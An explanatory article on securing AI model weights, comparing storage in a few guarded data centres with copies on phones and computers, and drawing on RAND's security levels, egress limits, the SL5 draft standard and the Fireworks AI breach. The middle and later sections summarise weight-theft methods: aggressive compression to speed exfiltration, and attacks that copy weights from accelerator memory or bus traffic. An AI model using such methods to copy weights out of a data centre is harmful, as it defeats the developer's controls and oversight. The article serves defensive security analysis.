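# Storing AI Model Weights in a Few Secured Sites or on Consumer Devices

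## Model weights and the places where copies are kept

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Siri, turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in one or more files. Running the trained model, called inference, reads these files without changing them.

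A developer can keep a few copies of a model's weights in well-protected data centres and sell access over the network, or it can send copies to users' phones and computers. Apple and Google do both, with different models in each place. The choice matters because anyone with a usable copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

### Why a copy is as good as the original

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the finished weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind them. According to RAND, they would still need computing power for inference, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or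 a piece of one) at the time. They would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but an attacker might be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

An exact copy of a model's weights produces the same model on any suitable machine. The copy lacks the systems the developer has built around the model on its own servers, including logs, usage limits, filters on inputs and outputs, and the ability to close accounts. Someone who holds a copy can also train it further and change how it behaves, including which requests it refuses. An encrypted copy, however, is of little use to someone without the key.

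A developer cannot recall a leaked copy. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the leak for some time, and everyone who receives the file can make more copies. Lawyers can get the file removed from particular websites, which slows the spread, but one surviving copy is enough to restart it. RAND wrote that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already been "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND adds that guarding particular copies of a model has no further value once the model is public.

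Weights can get out through a leak or theft. In a leak, usable weights reach people not entitled to them, either by accident or because a licit holder passes them on. A licit holder is a person or organisation that the developer allows to have a copy. Theft is when someone takes usable weights they have no right to.

### How big the file is

The size of the file follows from two numbers: how many weights (or parameters) the model has, and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so:

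size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

- 3 billion parameters at 2 bits: 3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.75 billion bytes, or 0.75 GB
- 20 billion parameters at 4 bits: 20 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 billion bytes, or 10 GB
- 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits: 1 trillion × 8 ÷ 8 = 1 trillion bytes, or 1 TB

The 0.75 GB case is close to a real model. Apple (2025) described its language model for phones as having about 3 billion parameters at 2 bits per weight. The actual file is somewhat larger because Apple keeps the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, at 4 bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, objects to descriptions of the scheme as uniformly 2-bit, and Apple's figure for the embedding table supports the objection. The 10 GB case matches the parameter count of Apple's largest device model in 2026, but the 4 bits per weight are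 an assumption, since Apple's June 2026 announcement of that model doesn't give a figure. Terabyte-sized models are kept in data centres. In 2024, RAND described frontier models as terabytes in size and counted this as an advantage for defenders, because a file that large is harder to copy unnoticed.

Quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, is much of the reason language models can fit on phones. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, Apple's 3-billion-parameter model would take 6 GB. Using two bits cuts that to an eighth, but each weight then has to be rounded to one of only four values. Apple simulated this rounding during training so that the model learned to compensate for it, then trained small add-on sets of weights to recover some of the lost quality. Scores changed only slightly on the two tests for which Apple gave results, falling by about 4.6%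 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and rising by 1.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Phones still limit model size. According to the chip survey, by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run language models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or 2 GB by the same formula.

### From one guarded site to open publication

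Developers can choose where to keep model weights because weights are a discrete file, and they can gather the copies in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts weights with research know-how, which developers would also like to keep secret but which spreads through documents, conversations and people's heads.

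The most concentrated arrangement is to keep the weights in a single data centre, where the developer controls the hardware, protects the building, and restricts and logs access. Users send inputs and receive outputs without access to the weights file. Only the software that runs the model and the few employees with permission can read it.

A popular service may outgrow one building. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and a developer that rents space in several regions puts at least one full copy of the weights in each. Because the cloud company controls the hardware, its administrators and technicians might then also be able to read the weights, unless the processor has protections that prevent this. A trusted execution environment (a sealed-off part of the chip) is meant to provide such protection. For example, Apple's most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs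 on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud. Apple states that its privacy guarantees still hold there, but those guarantees cover users' data and not the secrecy of the weights.

The developer can also let a customer run the model on the customer's own servers. The customer's administrators can then read the weights unless the developer has found a way to prevent it. Google and Apple reportedly have such an arrangement, with Google as the developer and Apple as the customer. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Apple has "complete access" to Google's Gemini model in Apple's own data centres. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the model has 1.2 trillion parameters and was modified for Apple's servers. At 8 bits per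 weight, it would take up 1.2 TB. Neither company has published these details. If they are right, Apple lawfully holds some of Google's most valuable weights, and Google depends on Apple's security as well as its own.

Some copies of closed weights, which the developer tries to keep secret, are stored on users' phones and computers. The user controls the hardware and can disconnect it, open it up or attach other equipment to it. The developer intends only the operating system or a particular app to read the file. Whether anyone else can read it depends on how well the protections withstand a person who has the device and plenty of time. Such copies are probably more common than most phone owners realise. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis, inventoried 320 model files on a single test device running Apple's iOS 26.1, for tasks including synthesising speech, ranking search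 results, managing power and filtering text messages.

The last kind is open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download and read on any hardware. A licence may restrict what people do with the model, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing the licence on machines it does not run.

The biggest jump in this range is from a customer's servers to consumer devices. Up to that point, the lawful holders are a handful of organisations that have signed contracts, employ security staff and have a great deal to lose. Once the weights are on consumer devices, there may be millions of holders, most of whom the developer has never dealt with individually.

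### What phones and computers held in 2026

Apple's June 2026 announcement lists two on-device models. AFM 3 Core succeeds the previous year's 3-billion-parameter model. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, about five times the limit the chip survey gives for flagship phones, and Apple reserves it for its most capable hardware.

Apple's Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters, fits on a consumer device because only part of it is active at any one time. A conventional language model must load all its weights into working memory, which is fast but scarce. Apple instead keeps all of Core Advanced in flash memory, the slower but larger storage that also holds photos and apps. Most of the model's weights belong to "experts", blocks that can be used or left idle. When a request arrives, a small part of the model selects suitable experts, and the device copies them into working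 memory beside a shared set of weights that is always active. Other models of this kind choose experts again for every token, but flash memory is too slow for that, so Core Advanced chooses them once per request and changes them only occasionally. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active, depending on the task. At 4 bits each, they would take up 0.5 to 2 GB of working memory, about as much as an ordinary phone model. For security, though, all 20 billion parameters matter, because the complete set of weights is on the device.

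The available evidence suggests that an iPhone carries Apple's weights and not Gemini's. In a joint statement of 12 January, Google (2026) and Apple announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple's executives gave a narrower account in June. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. AppleInsider, a trade publication, reported from a talk by the executives that both device models were distilled from Gemini. According to 9to5Mac, Apple's full access also lets its smaller models imitate Gemini's internal computations, which can teach them more than the answers alone. Apple's technical page confirms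 the parameter counts but describes Google's part only as a collaboration. If these accounts are right, someone who stole the weights from an iPhone would get a small model that had learned from Gemini but was far from equivalent to it.

Google's own on-device model is Gemini Nano. In April, Google (2026) reported that it was available on more than 140 million Android devices, though some may not have downloaded it. A system service called AICore downloads the model, updates it and runs it for apps. In its developer documentation, Google describes AICore as isolated from most other software on the phone and without direct internet access.

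The Chrome browser also brings Gemini Nano to desktop and laptop computers, where it is much more visible. 9to5Google (2026) found it on the user's disk in a file named "weights.bin". Chrome picks a version to suit the hardware, updates it in the background and deletes it when free space runs low. Users can delete it too, but Chrome downloads it again unless they turn the feature off. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reported in August that Google had confirmed the models take up about 4 GB.

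The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is harder to classify as having closed or open weights. Chou and Chang (2026) write in Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that it is built on Gemma 4, an open model. According to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026), seven phones supported Nano 4 by late August: four in Google's Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables. Google adds its own performance work before shipping Nano 4, and it may want to keep that work secret. But someone who extracted the weights from a Pixel 11 would probably gain little over someone who had downloaded Gemma 4 for free.

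### Who might try to take a copy

The amount of protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
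| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, in various professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes describe single operations, not organisations. A leading state can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Insiders have far less money and skill than criminal gangs, but the two share a class because insiders start with access and stopping them takes a comparable investment. RAND also defines five security levels, one for each class.

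RAND designed this scale for organisations, and its definitions of OC1, OC2 and the outside groups in OC3 specify that the attacker begins with no access to the target. That assumption does not hold for copies on consumer devices, because an attacker can own the device. A hobbyist with $1,000 could not expect to get near the weights in a well-run data centre, but could buy a phone that contains them in some protected form.

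Keeping weights in a few guarded sites gives attackers few targets and lets the developer monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. However, users must stay connected and send their data to someone else's machines. Storing copies on consumer devices removes both requirements, but it gives a copy to everyone who owns a compatible device, and the developer can't get those copies back if the protection fails.

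## Why weights in a few guarded sites are easier to protect

A thief needs only one usable copy of a model's weights. If a developer keeps three copies under heavy guard and an engineer leaves a fourth on a poorly protected test server, the model is only as safe as the test server. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to reach weights, and warns that attackers can use such a copy to bypass otherwise thorough security.

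Every site a developer adds is one more place where an attack could succeed. Each site that runs the model holds the complete weights, so keeping the copies in fewer sites doesn't make a theft any worse. A fire, a power cut or sabotage would be more disruptive, though, which is a good reason to have more than one site. Two or three sites are still few enough for a developer to guard them all to the same standard.

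### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or methods that could help someone steal weights. They include exploiting out-of-date software, stealing passwords, tampering with equipment before delivery, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Defending against one method does little to stop another. For example, even excellent software security won't stop an employee from taking a bribe. A developer therefore has to defend against every method at every site, which is feasible for two or three sites but much less so for fifty.

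Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, comes with a list of measures. The lists cover everything from passwords to hiring, but the rules on where the weights may be become steadily stricter:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights may be | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, with access logged | Not specified |
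| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | In a small number of centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | In physically separate setups, with hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
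| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | On a completely isolated network, or inside special tamper-resistant hardware | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to count any one layer's failure as a failure of the whole system.

Starting at SL2, RAND calls it critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with monitoring and access controls, because this is "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". A developer that ships weights to phones breaks SL2's storage rule for that model, however well the phones are protected.

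RAND offers these lists as a guide, not a formal standard. The experts largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024. It knew of no working example of the special hardware, for instance, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists such a module among the things the field needs to develop.

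### Fewer copies, people and programs

A developer can protect only the copies it knows about, but a researcher may copy the weights to another server for an experiment and then forget about them. At SL2, RAND asks the developer either to prevent such copies or to search the network for them regularly. At SL3, any new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies.

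The number of people with access also tends to fall with the number of sites. Each site needs its own technicians and administrators, often around the clock, and any of them could make a mistake, lose a password or give in to pressure. RAND's SL3 measures set explicit caps:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a system that limits how much data they get back.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
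- 20 people may make copies.

The experts disagreed about capping the number of people with access to the weights. Some said that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called so large a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To avoid the problem, RAND proposes letting people use the weights without being able to read them.

Members of the public who use a chatbot send text and get text back, so the software that handles their requests never needs to send out any weights. RAND wants the developer to follow an old principle in computer security by keeping that software small and simple and using as little outside code as possible. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that a determined attacker will eventually find a flaw in a program that offers many functions.

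Reviewers also have to consider the effect of running a harmless-looking function many times. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position in the file. One reading reveals almost nothing, but a program that made a million readings a second would copy all the weights of a trillion-parameter model in under 12 days.

Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, not just a narrow interface, so they fail RAND's SL3 test. RAND suggests doing this work on an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. Such rooms are expensive, and a developer that does this research in fewer places needs fewer of them.

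Reviewing an interface takes about the same effort whether the developer runs it at two sites or twenty, as long as every site runs exactly the same software. This is easier to ensure with few sites. RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all security-critical software and frequently comparing the running versions with it. Any mismatch may be a sign of a break-in, and the developer needs to correct it even if it turns out to be an honest mistake.

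Requiring more than one person to approve changes also helps. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

### Guards, and staff who can respond

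Physical security is the clearest case of a cost that rises with each site. One guard post needs 168 hours of cover a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Two posts at each of three sites would take about 25 people, and two posts at each of fifty sites would take 420. RAND's SL3 measures are a little more flexible, since they allow either locked doors or staffed checkpoints, with at least two between any public space and the machines. They also include frequent searches for intruders (hourly, for example) and routine searches for unauthorised devices (monthly, for example). Device searches matter because even a small device can do a lot of damage. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

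Guarded sites can use physical controls that have no equivalent for a phone. At SL4, one or two people cannot reach the machines without further approval, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them. SL5 adds armed guards, and even authorised staff may not work on the system alone.

Guards and locks mostly delay an attacker, which helps only if someone notices the attack. Attacks are easier to notice at a guarded site because very little is supposed to happen there. Requests come in, answers go out, and a small number of known employees do maintenance. At SL4, RAND expects the developer to be able to match every communication to one of a small set of well-understood activities. Any other communication raises an alert, and staff find out whether it was legitimate. On an ordinary office network, the same rule would produce more alerts than anyone could read.

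The developer can also set traps for intruders. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has any reason to use, so that opening the file exposes the intruder. RAND also notes that many experts doubt such traps work.

A security team has to investigate the alerts. Under RAND's security levels, an SL3 team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and an SL4 team has about 100, including at least ten with hands-on experience of capable state attackers. Such people are scarce, but if a developer has only two sites, the team can know both in detail.

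### Limiting how fast data can leave

Most of the measures so far would suit any valuable secret, but an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a site in a given time, works especially well for model weights because the files are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The limit holds even if the attacker has broken through every other defence, as long as they can't change the limit itself, so RAND wants SL4 sites to enforce it in hardware, for example with cables of limited capacity.

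The time needed to take the weights is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The table compares a 1 TB model with a 10 GB one, about the size of the largest models now on consumer devices. The last row uses an example from RAND's SL3 measures, where it applies to researchers running their own code on the weights.

| Outgoing data rate | 1 TB model | 10 GB model |
|---|---|---|
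| 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| 4 MB per second | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| 400 KB per hour | 285 years | 2.9 years |

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, a thief could steal the large model in an afternoon. With outgoing data limited to 1 MB per second, the theft would take more than a week, giving the security team time to notice. The small model could be stolen in under three hours even at the lower speed, and a consumer device has no limit on outgoing data.

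RAND saw this coming. It warned that if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities, limiting the data rate might stop being a workable defence.

#### The conflict with serving customers

A popular service has to send out a lot of data. A site that produces 1 million tokens per second for its users, at about 4 bytes per token, needs to send 4 MB per second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a 1 TB model in 2.9 days. The developer can't cap outgoing data below that rate without cutting off paying customers.

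An attacker who used all of the server's outgoing traffic would stop the service, and people would notice within minutes. An attacker who used 1% of it would need 289 days. The limit still helps, but it depends on the developer being able to tell stolen data from real answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing messages for stolen data. It also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which the server may send a message only in reply to an incoming request, so malicious software on the server can't send data out unprompted. The attacker also needs user accounts to receive the data, and the developer can check who opens those.

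RAND's limits are far stricter than 4 MB per second. At SL4, RAND suggests keeping a protected setup's total output below about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or 1.6 KB per second, enough for about 400 tokens per second. To serve 1 million tokens per second under this limit, the developer would need about 2,500 separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights, which would defeat the purpose of having only a few.

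RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate use. Others said that they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that both sides are partly right, because a strict limit causes little trouble where developers store the weights or do research on them, but a great deal where they use them to serve the public. RAND says that more research is needed to set the threshold.

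Limits on how much output each researcher can take protect weights better when fewer researchers have access. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might get 1 GB of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a 1 TB model, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

#### Compression on both sides

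Both the defender and the attacker can compress their data. Text compresses very well, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that defenders can use this to set tighter limits. If a site could compress its answers to a quarter of their size, the limit in the example could fall from 4 MB to 1 MB per second, and stealing the model would again take 11.6 days instead of 2.9. The paper also suggests a more radical design in which the most capable model never writes to users. Instead, a weaker model deals with users and sends short questions to the stronger one, whose replies are limited to a few bits.

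Weights are harder to compress than text, but a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later, whereas a developer who shrinks a model by quantisation needs the result to run quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much a thief could compress weights this way. They split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, and then did the same with the remaining errors. After unpacking the model, they trained it a little more to recover what it had lost.

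Compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight lowered its score on the MMLU exam by only 1.6%, after extra training on about 0.01% as much data as the original developer had used. At the same number of bits per weight, a model with 1 trillion parameters would shrink from 1 TB to 144 GB, which an attacker could copy out in 10 hours at 4 MB per second.

The evidence for large models is thinner. Brown and colleagues also compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits per weight, with much less repair training, and it scored 48.5% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress to 0.1 bits per weight, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a test of the repaired model's abilities.

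RAND had already advised developers to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits per weight, that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous, and that the "effective" size was at least ten times smaller than the file. For a model stored at 8 bits, the 1.15-bit result is within that tenfold margin, but compression to 0.1 bits, if it worked, would be well outside it.

Faster theft also leaves less time for detection. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula for this:

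chance of success = (1 − p)^T

Here, p is the chance that the developer detects the attack on any given day, and T is the number of days the attack takes. If p is 1%, an attack that takes 180 days succeeds 16% of the time. If the file were 16 times smaller, the attack would take about 11 days and succeed 89% of the time. In practice, the chance of detection probably varies from day to day, but the formula shows why a developer needs both a low limit and people watching.

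Even a perfect egress limit would not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's ordinary answers.

### A design for the highest level

The most detailed addition to RAND's work so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that a non-profit task force of security specialists published in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They acknowledge help from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though this doesn't mean those companies endorse the draft.

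The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network that can link several buildings over encrypted lines but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The inner layer consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no two may have a direct network connection. Staff who need to move more data than the limit on outgoing data allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and people may enter the protected areas only in pairs.

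The limit on outgoing data is also physical. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as the hard cap that still applies if monitoring fails. They note that this depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Where this is not true, they say, the company needs other controls. They suggest keeping the outputs small by, for example, deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or having the model write only the plan for an experiment and leaving the work to weaker models outside the enclave.

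The draft avoids much of the conflict with customers by focusing on models whose value comes mainly from work inside the company. Its main example is a company whose AI does most of its AI research. Such a model needs to send out far less data than a public chatbot. The draft leaves open how to train one model across several sites under these rules, since training normally involves constant, heavy traffic between machines. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

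Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up five levels for research know-how that parallel RAND's, with their own 44 attack vectors. They note that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its know-how. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States.

### What Anthropic says it does

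In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter rules called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's security measures, including more than 100 new controls, most of them standard practice at companies that take security seriously.

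Anthropic calls the egress limits experimental. The 2025 document describes them as "preliminary" and gives no figures. Anthropic expected the limits in time to be low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed. Setting the limits also improved its ability to detect attacks, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company also said that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

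To access the weights, an Anthropic employee has to identify themselves with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software, and code that affects the weights goes through extra review. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the 5% minimum in its own policy.

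Partners that run Anthropic's models in their own data centres must have equivalent controls, including approval by several people, access logs and protection against insiders. This matters because a developer that uses several cloud companies is only as secure as the weakest of them.

Anthropic says ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover states that target the company specifically, or employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The intended protection is roughly RAND's SL3, but without the full protection against insiders that SL3 requires.

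Anthropic has since reorganised its policy, announcing a third version in February (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the edition that took effect on 8 July, moves its notes on the ASL levels to an appendix. The main text now consists of recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of the company's goals, and regular reports on risk. The roadmap covers four areas, and the first, security, includes preventing the theft of Anthropic's models. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, to ask for an external review of the risk reports.

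## How weights or their capabilities can still leave a guarded site

A popular model may run on many rented machines, and a competitor can learn a lot from its answers alone. Both points weaken the case for a few guarded sites, which assumes that a developer can serve all its customers from a few places and that anyone who wants the model's abilities has to take the weights.

### Serving users multiplies the copies

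Weights are easiest to guard while the developer is training the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that during training the weights keep changing and stay within a small number of tightly managed clusters. Once the model is finished, the weights stop changing, and the developer loads identical copies onto accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), often in data centres owned by someone else. Each copy stays in the accelerators' memory as long as the service runs.

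The number of copies grows quickly with demand. If one server with eight accelerators can hold a 1 TB model and produce 5,000 tokens per second, a service that produces 1 million tokens per second needs 200 servers, each with a complete copy of the weights. These copies aren't much harder to protect than two if they all sit in one building behind the same guards, but when they are spread over several cloud companies and a dozen regions, their safety depends on technicians and guards whom the developer did not choose.

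Jain and colleagues describe three places from which an attacker could read the weights without breaking into the developer's own software:

- another machine on the same cloud network, perhaps one rented by a different customer
- another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed links
- a device that someone with physical access attaches to the server's wiring

Researchers have demonstrated two ways to copy a model from the hardware running it. In Hermes, they reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its accelerator. In TunnelS, a neighbouring machine with modified drivers copied the contents of accelerator memory at high speed while the model kept running. The TunnelS attacker sees only raw bytes, but can work out which bytes are which because common serving software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them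 in a predictable order.

These attacks also expose a gap in egress limits. Brown and colleagues assumed in their calculations that the thief has to send the weights out over the server's network and can't carry them away on a USB drive. A recording device inside the server, or a neighbouring machine with its own internet connection, may never use the connection the developer limits.

Confidential computing, which extends a trusted execution environment to cover the accelerators, gives the weights partial protection. It encrypts traffic between processor and accelerator and stops other software from reading the accelerator's memory. But according to Jain and colleagues, the weights in that memory stay unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who could probe the hardware directly might still read them. Jain and colleagues also estimate that confidential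 computing adds a delay of roughly 10–20%, and say that most inference runs without it as a result.

Jain and colleagues' software, CloakLM, shuffles the weights and scatters them around the memory so that stolen bytes are hard to reassemble. In tests on Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, it ran at close to normal speed. They present it as a way to make theft harder, not impossible, and an attacker who controls the server's operating system can defeat it. A developer can avoid sharing hardware with other customers by renting whole clusters, but it still has to trust the cloud company's staff.

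### What a few sites are worth to a state

Spreading copies of the weights across many places doesn't make any one copy less valuable, and it lets a thief choose where to attack. The common objection that storing weights at a few sites makes those sites irresistible targets is therefore only partly right.

A central site may keep older models, unreleased models and research code on the same network, so one break-in could expose all of them. A state that knows which few sites hold the weights can also spend years studying those sites, recruiting their staff and compromising their suppliers.

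Model weights are valuable enough to make such an effort worthwhile. RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading state group costs up to $10 million. If the weights are valued only at their reported training costs, a $10 million attempt would break even with a 13% chance of getting GPT-4 or a 5% chance of getting Gemini Ultra.

A state may care more about catching up than about saving money. Gekker and colleagues warn that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If so, a thief would gain only months over what anyone can download. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, however, which may be what a state wants most.

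Some of RAND's experts thought that even well-run sites could not keep such an attacker out. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed the research, also concluded that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They expect some improvements to be fairly quick, but think that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, so a developer may not know whom it is defending against.

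### Why the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. The Meta and Mistral cases that RAND cited were leaks.

The public learns of a theft only if someone notices it, establishes that the weights were taken, and discloses it. Any of these steps can fail. The developer may never notice the copying, or it may find out and stay silent to avoid alarming customers and investors, or because investigators ask it to. A state that has stolen a model also has strong reason to keep the theft secret.

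A simple formula shows how much this matters. If q is the chance that any one theft becomes public, and n is the number of thefts, then:

chance that no theft becomes public = (1 − q)^n

If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret only about 13% of the time, so the lack of known thefts would be reassuring. If the chance were 10%, all three would stay secret 73% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, and it probably varies widely between thieves. People would notice within days if criminals put a leading closed model up for download, so the lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence that this hasn't happened. It is only weak evidence that no intelligence agency is running a stolen model on its own machines.

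### The Fireworks AI breach

In November 2026, Fireworks AI disclosed that intruders had reached model weights, although no public account describes the theft of a complete model. The California company runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. It mainly offers open models, and customers can also train their own versions on its machines.

The table combines three accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the statements of Fireworks and its customers. *Fireworks AI incident* (Notion, 2026) covers what Fireworks told Notion, a maker of workplace software. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises Fireworks' bulletins for Chinese readers.

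| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks's research machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | The intruder uses that incident to reach Fireworks's development machines and run a program there |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data, which turns out to be test data |
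| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have reached customer data too |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an update that mentions incomplete model weights |

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data. In an update 34 days after the discovery, having brought in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks, it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. (Secrets here are passwords and digital keys.) Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) ties this finding to the first break-in, in early October. If that is right, Fireworks had not yet found the evidence when it issued its first bulletin.

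It isn't clear what "incomplete" means. The intruders may have reached only parts of some files, or models that customers had not finished training. 杨 reads it the second way. The difference affects how serious the loss was, because a half-trained model may still work, whereas a fragment of a file may not. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but RAND advises developers to plan for the possibility that part is enough. Since Fireworks mostly hosts open models, many of the weights were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The breach is therefore not a known theft of a leading closed model.

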